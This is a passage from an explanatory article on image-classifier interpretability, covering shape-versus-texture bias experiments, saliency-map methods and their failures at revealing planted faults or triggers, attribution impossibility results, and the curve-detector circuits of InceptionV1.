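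The two groups also divide up images differently. For Geirhos and colleagues, a texture can contain small shapes, as in the picture full of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape, and could say the same of much else that Geirhos and colleagues call texture. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest on the claim that ResNet-50 needs little of an object's overall layout, since the network kept 83% of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle. But people kept even more, so this test doesn't reproduce the striking contrast between people and networks.

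### Invisible keyboards and rearranged wolves

The newest re-examination, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of the original images are hard to recognise. In one, the texture of an elephant obscures the shape of a keyboard. The researchers showed images to 88 people and measured how much their answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for the textures in the 2018 images was only 0.29.

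They also criticise the formula. A network that gets the shape right in 8% of images and the texture right in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that scores 80% and 20%. Restricting the answers to 16 categories also inflates the networks' scores. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and rabbit isn't on the list, the experimenter records "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all 1,000 labels, convolutional networks on average got the shape right in 4% of the 2018 images and the texture right in 21%.

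Kim and colleagues' replacement set has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows only shape or only texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the correct label first among all 1,000 labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. On this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. However, Kim and colleagues chose categories and images so that both cues would be easy for people and networks to recognise, which may partly explain the score near 0.5. The test also can't show which cue a network would follow if the two conflicted, because it presents them separately.

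In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks use the overall arrangement of an object's parts. They generated sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network scores only if it labels both images correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. ResNet-50 scored 17%. Training on restyled images, which had greatly raised shape bias, made little or no difference to this score, so it doesn't seem to teach a network how the parts fit together.

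All these experiments change images and record labels, and their measurements could all be correct. Yet one could conclude that ResNet-50 relies on texture, local shape, or both about equally, depending on the images used. The 2018 experiment ruled out the idea that networks recognise objects as people do, by their overall shape. It could not show whether they rely on texture or local shape, because nobody had built images that would distinguish the two.

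### Newer models

Many newer models show a much stronger shape bias on the 2018 images. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that a 2021 re-test of 52 networks found some with a stronger shape bias, though still much weaker than people's. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) turned three text-to-image models into classifiers. Their shape biases were 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, about the same range as individual people's.

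Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. When these models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. The researchers also obtained scores as low as 49% and as high as 72% by changing only the prompt, so a single score for such a model reflects both the model and its prompt.

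Those models, among them GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now old, and comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. *CueClash* (2026) tests frontier vision-language models on how objects are placed in three-dimensional space, not on texture and shape. The choice of images still affects the results for newer networks. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They found a statistically significant shape preference in one version with the 2018 images and in all three with the new images.

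### What a circuit would have to add

Anyone who knew that the invented network gives 3 points for texture and 2 for shape could have predicted both of its results without making any images. A circuit-level explanation of ResNet-50 would have to provide equivalent information. It would identify the units that respond to elephant skin and those that respond to the outline of a cat, trace the weights from them to the label scores, and predict how much removing either group would change the shape bias. It might also show that no unit distinguishes texture from local shape, in which case part of the dispute is about a human distinction that is absent from the network.

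Researchers have found parts of such an explanation. Gavrikov and colleagues cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) among the evidence that information about shape can survive in the layers before the final classification, even in networks whose labels follow texture. This observation of internals does not show what the later layers do with the information. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports an intervention in which silencing all but the strongest activations in trained networks increased their shape bias. It concludes that strong activations carry structure and weak ones carry mostly texture. But Doshi and colleagues found that this kind of pruning had no effect on the anagram score, so "structure" here probably does not mean the arrangement of the whole object.

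Doshi and colleagues come closest to a mechanism, in DINOv2, a transformer that divides an image into patches and combines information across them through attention. The anagram score collapsed when they restricted each patch in the middle layers to information from patches at most two steps away, but barely changed when they allowed only information from farther away. This shows roughly where in the network the arrangement of parts matters and over what distance, but not which units are involved or what they compute. Nobody appears to have published a circuit-level explanation of the preference for texture, even for InceptionV1, the image classifier whose units researchers have studied most closely.

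## Heat maps: the wolf classifier, the randomised network and planted faults

The texture experiments show how a classifier behaves across thousands of images. Someone puzzled by a single photograph usually has a narrower question, such as which parts of it led the network to classify it as a wolf. Heat maps are the standard way to find out. Olah named his field partly to distance it from heat maps, but their record is more mixed than that suggests. They have worked best when someone already suspected the fault.

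### A heat map from the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with the simplest possible classifier, one whose score for a label is a weighted sum of the pixels. In such a classifier the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A real network's score isn't a weighted sum, but close to any particular photograph it behaves roughly like one:

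S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at the photograph I₀

Here S(I) is the label's score for an image I, and w is the gradient. Each number in w says how fast the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly and everything else stays the same. A computer finds all these numbers in a single backward pass through the network, using the same kind of calculation that adjusts the weights during training. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

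brightness of a pixel in the map = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

The maps do carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined them with a program that groups pixels by colour and entered the resulting system in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. It failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained without being given the positions of objects, only their labels.

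A gradient map describes only how the network's output responds to its input, even though the backward pass that computes it uses the network's weights. Nudging each pixel value in turn and recording how the score changes would give nearly the same numbers.

A gradient map shows the effect of small changes in the input, which can differ from the effect of large ones. Network C, the toy wolf detector described earlier, has one unit that handles wolves on snow and another that handles wolves on bare ground. Suppose a picture has full snow (x₁ = 1) and a nearly complete wolf's face (x₂ = 0.9). Only the first unit is active, and its activation is 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. A small change in the snow changes this number as much as an equal change in the face, so the map would mark the two as equally important. The map is correct about small changes, since reducing the snow to 0.9 lowers the output to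 0.8. But removing the snow altogether activates the second unit instead, and the output is still 0.9, so a viewer would be wrong to conclude from the map that the network needs snow.

### LIME: hiding patches

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), a method that makes larger changes to the input and works on any classifier because it never uses the weights.

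A program first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's score for every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum of the visible patches that comes close to those scores. If z′₁ is 1 when the first patch is visible and 0 when it is grey, and so on for the others, the sum is

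g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + w₃z′₃ + …

and the program chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and f(z) is the classifier's score for it. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original, with D measuring how far a copy is from the original and σ setting how quickly the influence falls off. The user also limits how many patches may have a weight other than zero, since nobody can take in hundreds. The heat map highlights the patches with the largest positive weights.

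Suppose a photograph has only three patches: snow, a wolf's face and some trees. The program tries the original and three copies, each with a different patch hidden, and π is 1 for the original and 0.5 for each copy.

| Visible patches | Classifier's score for "wolf" | π | Score from the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, face, trees | 0.88 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Face, trees | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Snow, trees | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
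| Snow, face | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Weights of 0.7 for the snow, 0.2 for the face and 0 for the trees give the smallest total error. The fitted sum then differs from every score by 0.02. The heat map would highlight the snow.

Each row of this table records an experiment. When the program hides the snow, the score drops from 0.88 to 0.22. Hiding the snow is an intervention by Woodward's test, so people who call LIME "correlational" are using the word loosely. Two other steps are weaker. The grey used to cover patches can also affect the score, and the fitted sum can only add up separate contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues point out two further limits. Hiding patches could never explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the score depends on the patches in a complicated way even near the original photograph, no weighted sum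 will describe it well, although the user can measure how poor the fit is.

A good fit doesn't guarantee the right explanation either. In the picture where the gradient was the same for snow and face, hiding the snow leaves network C's output at 0.9, and hiding the face, with or without the snow, brings it to 0. LIME would therefore give the face a weight of 0.9 and the snow a weight of 0, with no error. Those weights perfectly describe network A, which simply passes on the face. The gradient and LIME disagree about the snow, although each is right about the kind of change it makes.

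### Twenty photographs of wolves and huskies

For their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They ran these through Google's Inception network and trained a simple classifier on the activations from one of its early layers to tell the two animals apart. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

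They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the students' answers and judged by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

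| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, and the kind of result people hope for from heat maps. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking again or from guessing what the experimenters wanted. The fault was also very easy to spot, and twelve students had named the background before seeing any explanation, helped by two mistakes that both pointed to it.

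The same paper has a stronger result on text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and removed many misleading words from the training data of one. The classifier trained on uncleaned data did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on a new collection of websites (57.3% against 69.0%). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-out posts would have picked the wrong one. Most of the people who saw explanations picked the right one. They weren't experts in machine learning, but they knew enough about religion to see that "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with it.

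### Scrambling the network

A viewer tends to believe a heat map that outlines the animal. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outline is a poor reason to believe the map, by testing whether such maps depend on the network at all.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers. It did this in 17 stages, from the layer that produces the label scores back towards the pixels. At each stage it compared a new heat map of the same photograph with the original. A network with a random final layer already gives meaningless labels, so a map that explains the labels ought to change from the first stage. The paper repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

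In a second test they shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. Their network memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If the map of a handwritten zero looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't explain how the correctly trained network recognises zeros.

| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
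|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a small change in each pixel | Passed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer, then adds them up | Passed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Mixed |
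| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map | Failed |

Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. With the two mixed methods, a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several stages of randomisation. But someone looking only at the picture would miss that the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as randomisation began.

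The results are mixed because both methods multiply gradients by the image. In the handwritten digits the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there whatever the gradient is. The map therefore has the shape of the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. An edge detector does not use a classifier, yet its output closely resembles the maps that failed. A person who sees a crisply outlined bird may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph.

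*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a map of the trained network should mark that object and a map of a random network should favour neither. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on these tasks, and the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. This seems right as a criticism of the ranking. The problem remains for guided backpropagation on an ordinary photograph of one bird, where the map would have looked much the same for a network with random weights.

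A pass is also limited evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the network's weights. A map that coloured each pixel by a random number computed from the weights would pass, since it would change completely whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing. Papers on newer methods often report a pass. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports one on a ResNet-18 for a method based on wavelets, which split an image into patterns of different sizes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports one for a transformer designed so that each patch's contribution can be mapped. The order of importance in its maps changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, although a second measure showed more similarity. Testing whether such maps would help someone find a fault needs a different experiment.

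### Faults the user doesn't suspect

The usual design is the one Ribeiro and colleagues used: plant a fault, so that the right answer is known, and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, applied it to people who don't know what to look for. They wanted to resolve a conflict between successes like the snow and later studies in which people struggled to find such faults. (They describe the snow as a weakness of Inception itself, but Inception only supplied the activations for Ribeiro and colleagues' deliberately bad classifier.)

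They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, to grade X-rays of knees, and to name dog breeds. In each case they marked the training images of one class with a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

An ideal heat map of a faulty network would mark only the tag. The researchers scored real maps by their similarity to this ideal, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They also scored the maps of sound networks against it. Those networks ignored the tag, so their maps should not have marked it.

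| Similarity to a map of the tag alone | Hands, faulty network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty networks highlight the tag, so they can help confirm a suspicion, but the maps of the sound networks highlight it too. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the tag slightly more for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. Guided backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test, had the highest score for finding the tag in all three tasks, partly because its maps readily marked the tag in any network.

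Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images. To simulate this, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on untagged images, and concluded that the methods gave no sign of the fault. The results were slightly better than that conclusion suggests. For the hands, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user who has only the faulty network can't make this comparison, and a heat map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

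They also asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and some saw only the classifier's answers. Others saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a label depends on a concept the user defines with examples. The researchers warned half the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

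| | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations were of some use, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated it 3, while people who saw only its answers rated it 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a classifier with that rating might well be put into use. Only the group with both the warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV tests for a shortcut only if the user has thought of it.

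*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic. It proposes a different way to score how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, which allows different kinds of explanation to be compared. Its subtitle says that some of them "may be effective", which is still a modest claim for tools that people use to check medical classifiers.

### Planted triggers

A trigger is a feature that someone has deliberately trained a network to respond to with a particular wrong label. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used small pictures pasted into the image, styles applied to the whole image, and ordinary objects. One of these objects was a fork, which made the network label any photograph containing it as a cicada. The network's accuracy on normal photographs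 fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a test set would not have revealed the triggers.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on an easy version of the task, in which the images already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's true position. They used the ResNet-50 and a second network, VGG-19, and ran an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion, which slides a cover across the image and records how the score changes, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks. That method goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The gradient, LIME and a few others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

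Occlusion may have won because it was the simplest intervention on the list. Covering the trigger removes its effect, and the score measures that change directly. The task also suited occlusion, because a pasted picture occupies one compact area. Casper and colleagues warn that the method does badly with very small or very large features, and with features that work only in combination.

The harder version of the task was to find a trigger without an image that contains it. Heat maps can't do this because they only mark existing images. Casper and colleagues tried nine methods that create images meant to reveal the trigger, for example by adjusting an artificial image until the network confidently gives it the wrong label. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better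 than chance, but none helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed an image's style.

The two halves of the study aren't directly comparable, because one measured pixel overlap and the other measured people's choices. Casper and colleagues reasonably say only that the image-making methods achieve more with less. They add that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, because training tends to associate a trigger very strongly with its label.

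One of their results bears on the second standard of understanding. Some of the artificial images came from feature visualisation, the technique Olah used to tell a dog-head detector from a fur detector. Casper and colleagues applied it to the unit for the wrong label and to the ten units in the layer before it that most influenced that label. The pictures of the inner units were less helpful, so looking inside the network without working out how its parts connect was worse than looking at its output. The researchers think this is because a trigger usually activates a pattern across many units, and each unit also responds to things unrelated to the trigger.

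### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Planted faults test a method on particular networks. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a method could establish about any network. Such a method assigns each pixel or patch a number, called an attribution, and the heat map displays these numbers. The theorems cover methods with two properties that their designers usually consider advantages.

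A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the network's score for the image and its average score for some baseline, such as an all-black image:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method based on a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

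A network with one pixel is enough to show the difficulty. Let the pixel's brightness be x = 0.5, with black (x = 0) as the baseline, and compare two networks:

- The first outputs 0.1 + x, so its score rises steadily as the pixel gets brighter.
- The second outputs 0.1 + 2x up to x = 0.4, where it reaches 0.9, and then falls by 0.3 for every further 0.1 of brightness.

Both networks output 0.1 for black and 0.6 for the actual pixel, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both cases. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first network's score and lowers the second's. The attribution depends only on the scores for black and for the actual pixel, but the user wants to know how the score changes near the actual pixel. Linearity extends the argument to images with more pixels, because one can choose networks in which the other pixels make no difference.

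Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any two ways a score might respond to changes in a pixel near its present value, there are networks that respond in those ways and receive the same attribution. Someone with only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling which kind of network they have. If a test based on attributions is guaranteed to flag a network that depends on a watermark at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate of clearing networks that ignore the watermark can be no higher than 20%. The proof requires a baseline that reaches outside the range of changes in question and networks flexible enough to bend as the second one does, as ordinary image classifiers are.

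These guarantees concern the worst case, and a trained network might never behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images and tried to predict how the scores would respond to changes in single pixels. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did about the same, although they sometimes did much better on tabular data. Single pixels are a severe test, since one pixel rarely decides a label and people read heat maps by region, but the theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

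*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. It then builds networks that sort features into groups as part of making a prediction. This helps people who can choose what kind of network to use, but not those who have to judge an existing one.

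Bilodeau and colleagues leave two ways out for existing networks. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, since that is what it measures. For larger ones, they recommend asking the network directly. To find out whether a watermark affects the score, a user can change the watermark many times at random and see whether the score ever moves. If the score can't change too steeply, the chance of catching a real effect after n tries on one pixel is

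1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect worth catching, δ is the size of the change to the pixel and L is the steepest possible slope. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 tries for ten pixels and a chance of just over 90%, and a real watermark covers far more than ten.

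Their remedy for a misleading heat map is thus a better experiment on inputs, which doesn't require studying circuits. However, the user must choose which pixels to change. That is easy for someone who suspects the watermark, but the participants who rated the faulty dog classifier without a warning had no such suspicion.

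## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: an explanation read from the weights

If researchers could read a network's weights, they could discover that it relies on a watermark nobody suspected. In image classifiers, they have come closest to reading the weights with ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves.

### Ten neurons and a circle of angles

The ten neurons are in a layer called mixed3b, which comes well before the layers that contain units for dog heads. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and has its own preferred angle. One neuron activates most for an arch, another for the same arch tipped to one side, and so on around the circle. As a curve turns away from a neuron's preferred angle, the activation gradually falls to zero.

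The neurons respond more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the curve differ. They also respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. Nobody has established why, but it may be because curves in photographs often have these lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the minute marks on a clock.

Curve detectors respond at only about 10% of positions in ImageNet photographs. For the neuron the researchers studied most closely, the weighted sum averages about −200 before negative values are set to zero.

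Most researchers accept that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Olah and colleagues chose curves partly because they fall between these cases. Curves are also convenient to study, since a computer can draw any number of them and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. Success with curves therefore doesn't show that the same methods would work on neurons deeper in the network.

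### What makes a curve detector fire

Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four of them concern which images activate the neurons.

Feature visualisation generates an image that maximises a neuron's activation. For curve detectors the result is always a curve, even when the researchers explicitly optimise for variety. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that the technique's reliability is doubtful, that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that images that haven't been hand-picked are often hard to interpret. The varied images partly answer this for curve detectors, but they only show what activates a neuron most strongly, and it could also respond weakly to something else.

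As a check on that, the researchers sampled ImageNet photographs at every level of activation, not only the highest. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the neuron might detect clocks instead. To test this, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer had contributed to the neuron's activation, and found that the contributions came from the curves in the photographs. This method resembles a heat map, but it is more reliable than most because it covers a single step. Before the cut-off, a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so each contribution is an activation multiplied by a weight.

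Nick Cammarata, who did much of the detailed work on these neurons, also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He grouped them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle, and images with no curve, and these groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he would call curves probably produce a weak activation or none. The researchers therefore weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 at one position in a thousand counts as much as one of 5 at one position in ten. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and they did find faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Still, the 55% figure is less decisive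 evidence for a curve detector than the pictures of perfect curves appear to be.

To test the neurons more systematically, the researchers drew curves at many angles and radii, with and without colour and filling. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness had little effect. They also responded to straight edges and sharp corners, but less than to rounded shapes. However, barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

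For the remaining test, which Olah and colleagues call joint tuning, they rotated photographs that activate one detector. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next angle rose. This suggests that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same feature rather than ten features that are merely similar.

Recording a neuron's response to sampled photographs counts as observation of internals. Feature visualisation, artificial curves and rotation fall between two of the four kinds of evidence, because the researchers intervened on the input but recorded an activation inside the network, not the label. Such experiments can establish what makes a neuron fire, but not whether its firing affects the label.

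Neuroscientists use much the same methods on living cells, and some have tried them on image classifiers. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied single units this way and found many that respond selectively to the curvature of a boundary wherever it appears. Cells in V4, an area of the visual cortex, are known to do the same. The finding supports the existence of curve-sensitive units, but it doesn't explain how a network computes curvature.

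### Weights in the shape of a curve

Researchers can read the explanation from the weights. They had often looked at a network's first layer of weights, which connects directly to the pixels, but rarely at later ones. *Visualizing Weights*, another article in the Circuits thread, states that, to its authors' knowledge, the project was the first to match the weights between inner layers to meaningful algorithms.

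The first units in the curve circuit take in pixels and respond to edges at particular angles. The next layers combine these edges into short lines, then into longer lines and simple curves. In mixed3b, the network combines the lines and simple curves into full curve detectors.

A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one, with one weight for every relative position. When the two detectors have the same angle, the large positive weights trace out the curve, and the surrounding weights are negative or close to zero. A curve found by an early detector therefore raises the full detector's activation if it lies along that path and has the matching orientation. Early detectors for the opposing angle have negative weights along the same path. If the angles differ slightly, the positive weights tend to be larger on the side where the two detectors line up better.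 The grids for the next detector in the family look like rotated versions of these.

A made-up arch detector shows why this works. At each of three positions, left, middle and right, earlier units each detect edges at one of four angles. The detector multiplies their outputs by the following weights and adds up the results, with a bias of zero.

| Position | Rising edge (45°) | Flat edge (0°) | Falling edge (−45°) | Upright edge (90°) |
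|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. At each position, the weight is +1 for the edge the arch has there, −1 for an edge perpendicular to that edge, and 0 for anything else.

arch: 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

flat line: 0 + 1 + 0 = 1

inverted arch: −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the cut-off turns into 0

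The inverted arch contains the same three edges as the arch, but two are in the wrong places. A detector that only counted edges would give both shapes the same score. Without the negative weights, the inverted arch would score 1, the same as the flat line. A pointed roof, which rises on the left, falls on the right and has no flat edge in the middle, scores 2. This matches the order the researchers found with real curve detectors, which respond partially to corners and more strongly to rounder shapes. A bias of −1 would lower every score by 1, so the detector would not respond to flat lines.

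Swapping the columns for rising and falling edges gives a detector for inverted arches. The real circuit has a similar kind of symmetry. Someone who understands one curve detector can explain the other nine by rotation, and the same is true of many of the earlier units. The researchers estimate that this simplifies the explanation by roughly a factor of 50.

The real circuit is less tidy than the made-up one. It has many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues don't understand, though they see no sign in the weights of a second cause that would activate the neurons. The grids are also a simplification. InceptionV1 first condenses the previous layer into a smaller set of intermediate units, then applies the 5 by 5 weights to those. To get the grids, the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the cut-off at zero in between.

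Because of that cut-off, a picture of the combined weights can exaggerate how strongly one unit suppresses another. Suppose an intermediate unit computes max(0, a − b) from two earlier activations, and a later neuron multiplies the result by 2. The combined weights are 2 for a and −2 for b. For a = 1 and b = 3, the combined weights give a contribution of −4, but the intermediate unit outputs 0, so the real contribution is 0.

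The weights leading out of the curve detectors are further evidence. The neurons in the next layer that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and the surfaces of rounded objects, and the weights are arranged as one would expect for those shapes. A circle detector, for instance, needs curves at different angles in different places. One neuron in that layer looked like an ordinary curve detector with odd extra responses at two other angles, but photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

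Reading the weights into or out of a neuron is a way of observing the network's internals. It shows how a curve could affect circle detectors and other later units, but it doesn't trace the effect to a label such as "wall clock". The account of the curve detectors therefore doesn't meet the strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation.

Because of the same gap, it doesn't settle whether InceptionV1 classifies by texture or by shape. The network clearly computes information about curves, but a curve with a radius of 60 pixels is a fairly local piece of shape, and computing this information doesn't show how much the network's labels depend on it.

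### Ten neurons written by hand

If the researchers understood the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. Olah did this, and Cammarata developed the result further. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents a small network with hand-chosen weights that follow the paper's account of how lines and simpler curves combine. Olah and colleagues call it a "cleanroom" version, an engineering term for rebuilding something from a description of how it works without copying the original.

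Cammarata and colleagues showed artificial curves to both the hand-written neurons and those of InceptionV1. They report that the hand-written neurons approximate the originals across a range of radii and angles, but are less robust to variations in colour and texture. Much of the computation in InceptionV1's early layers presumably makes it less sensitive to such variations, and the core algorithm that was written by hand omits that computation.

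Writing the network by hand is an unusually demanding test of an explanation, because the network won't work if a step is missing, while a sentence about edges combining into curves can still sound plausible. The test's weakness is that two networks can behave the same way and work differently, as the toy wolf detectors A and C do. A hand-written network that behaves like the original is therefore only a how-possibly explanation on its own. The evidence that InceptionV1 actually works this way comes from its weights, and the hand-written version shows that the pattern in those weights is enough to detect curves.

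To test the hand-coded neurons by intervention, a researcher would have to put them into InceptionV1 in place of the natural ones and see whether the labels stay the same. Comparing two separate networks doesn't do this. Neel Nanda reports such a test in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. He writes that the researchers inserted their hand-coded neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he doesn't say how much they recovered. His list includes the question of how much performance hand-coded curve detectors can recover, especially if they handle colour.

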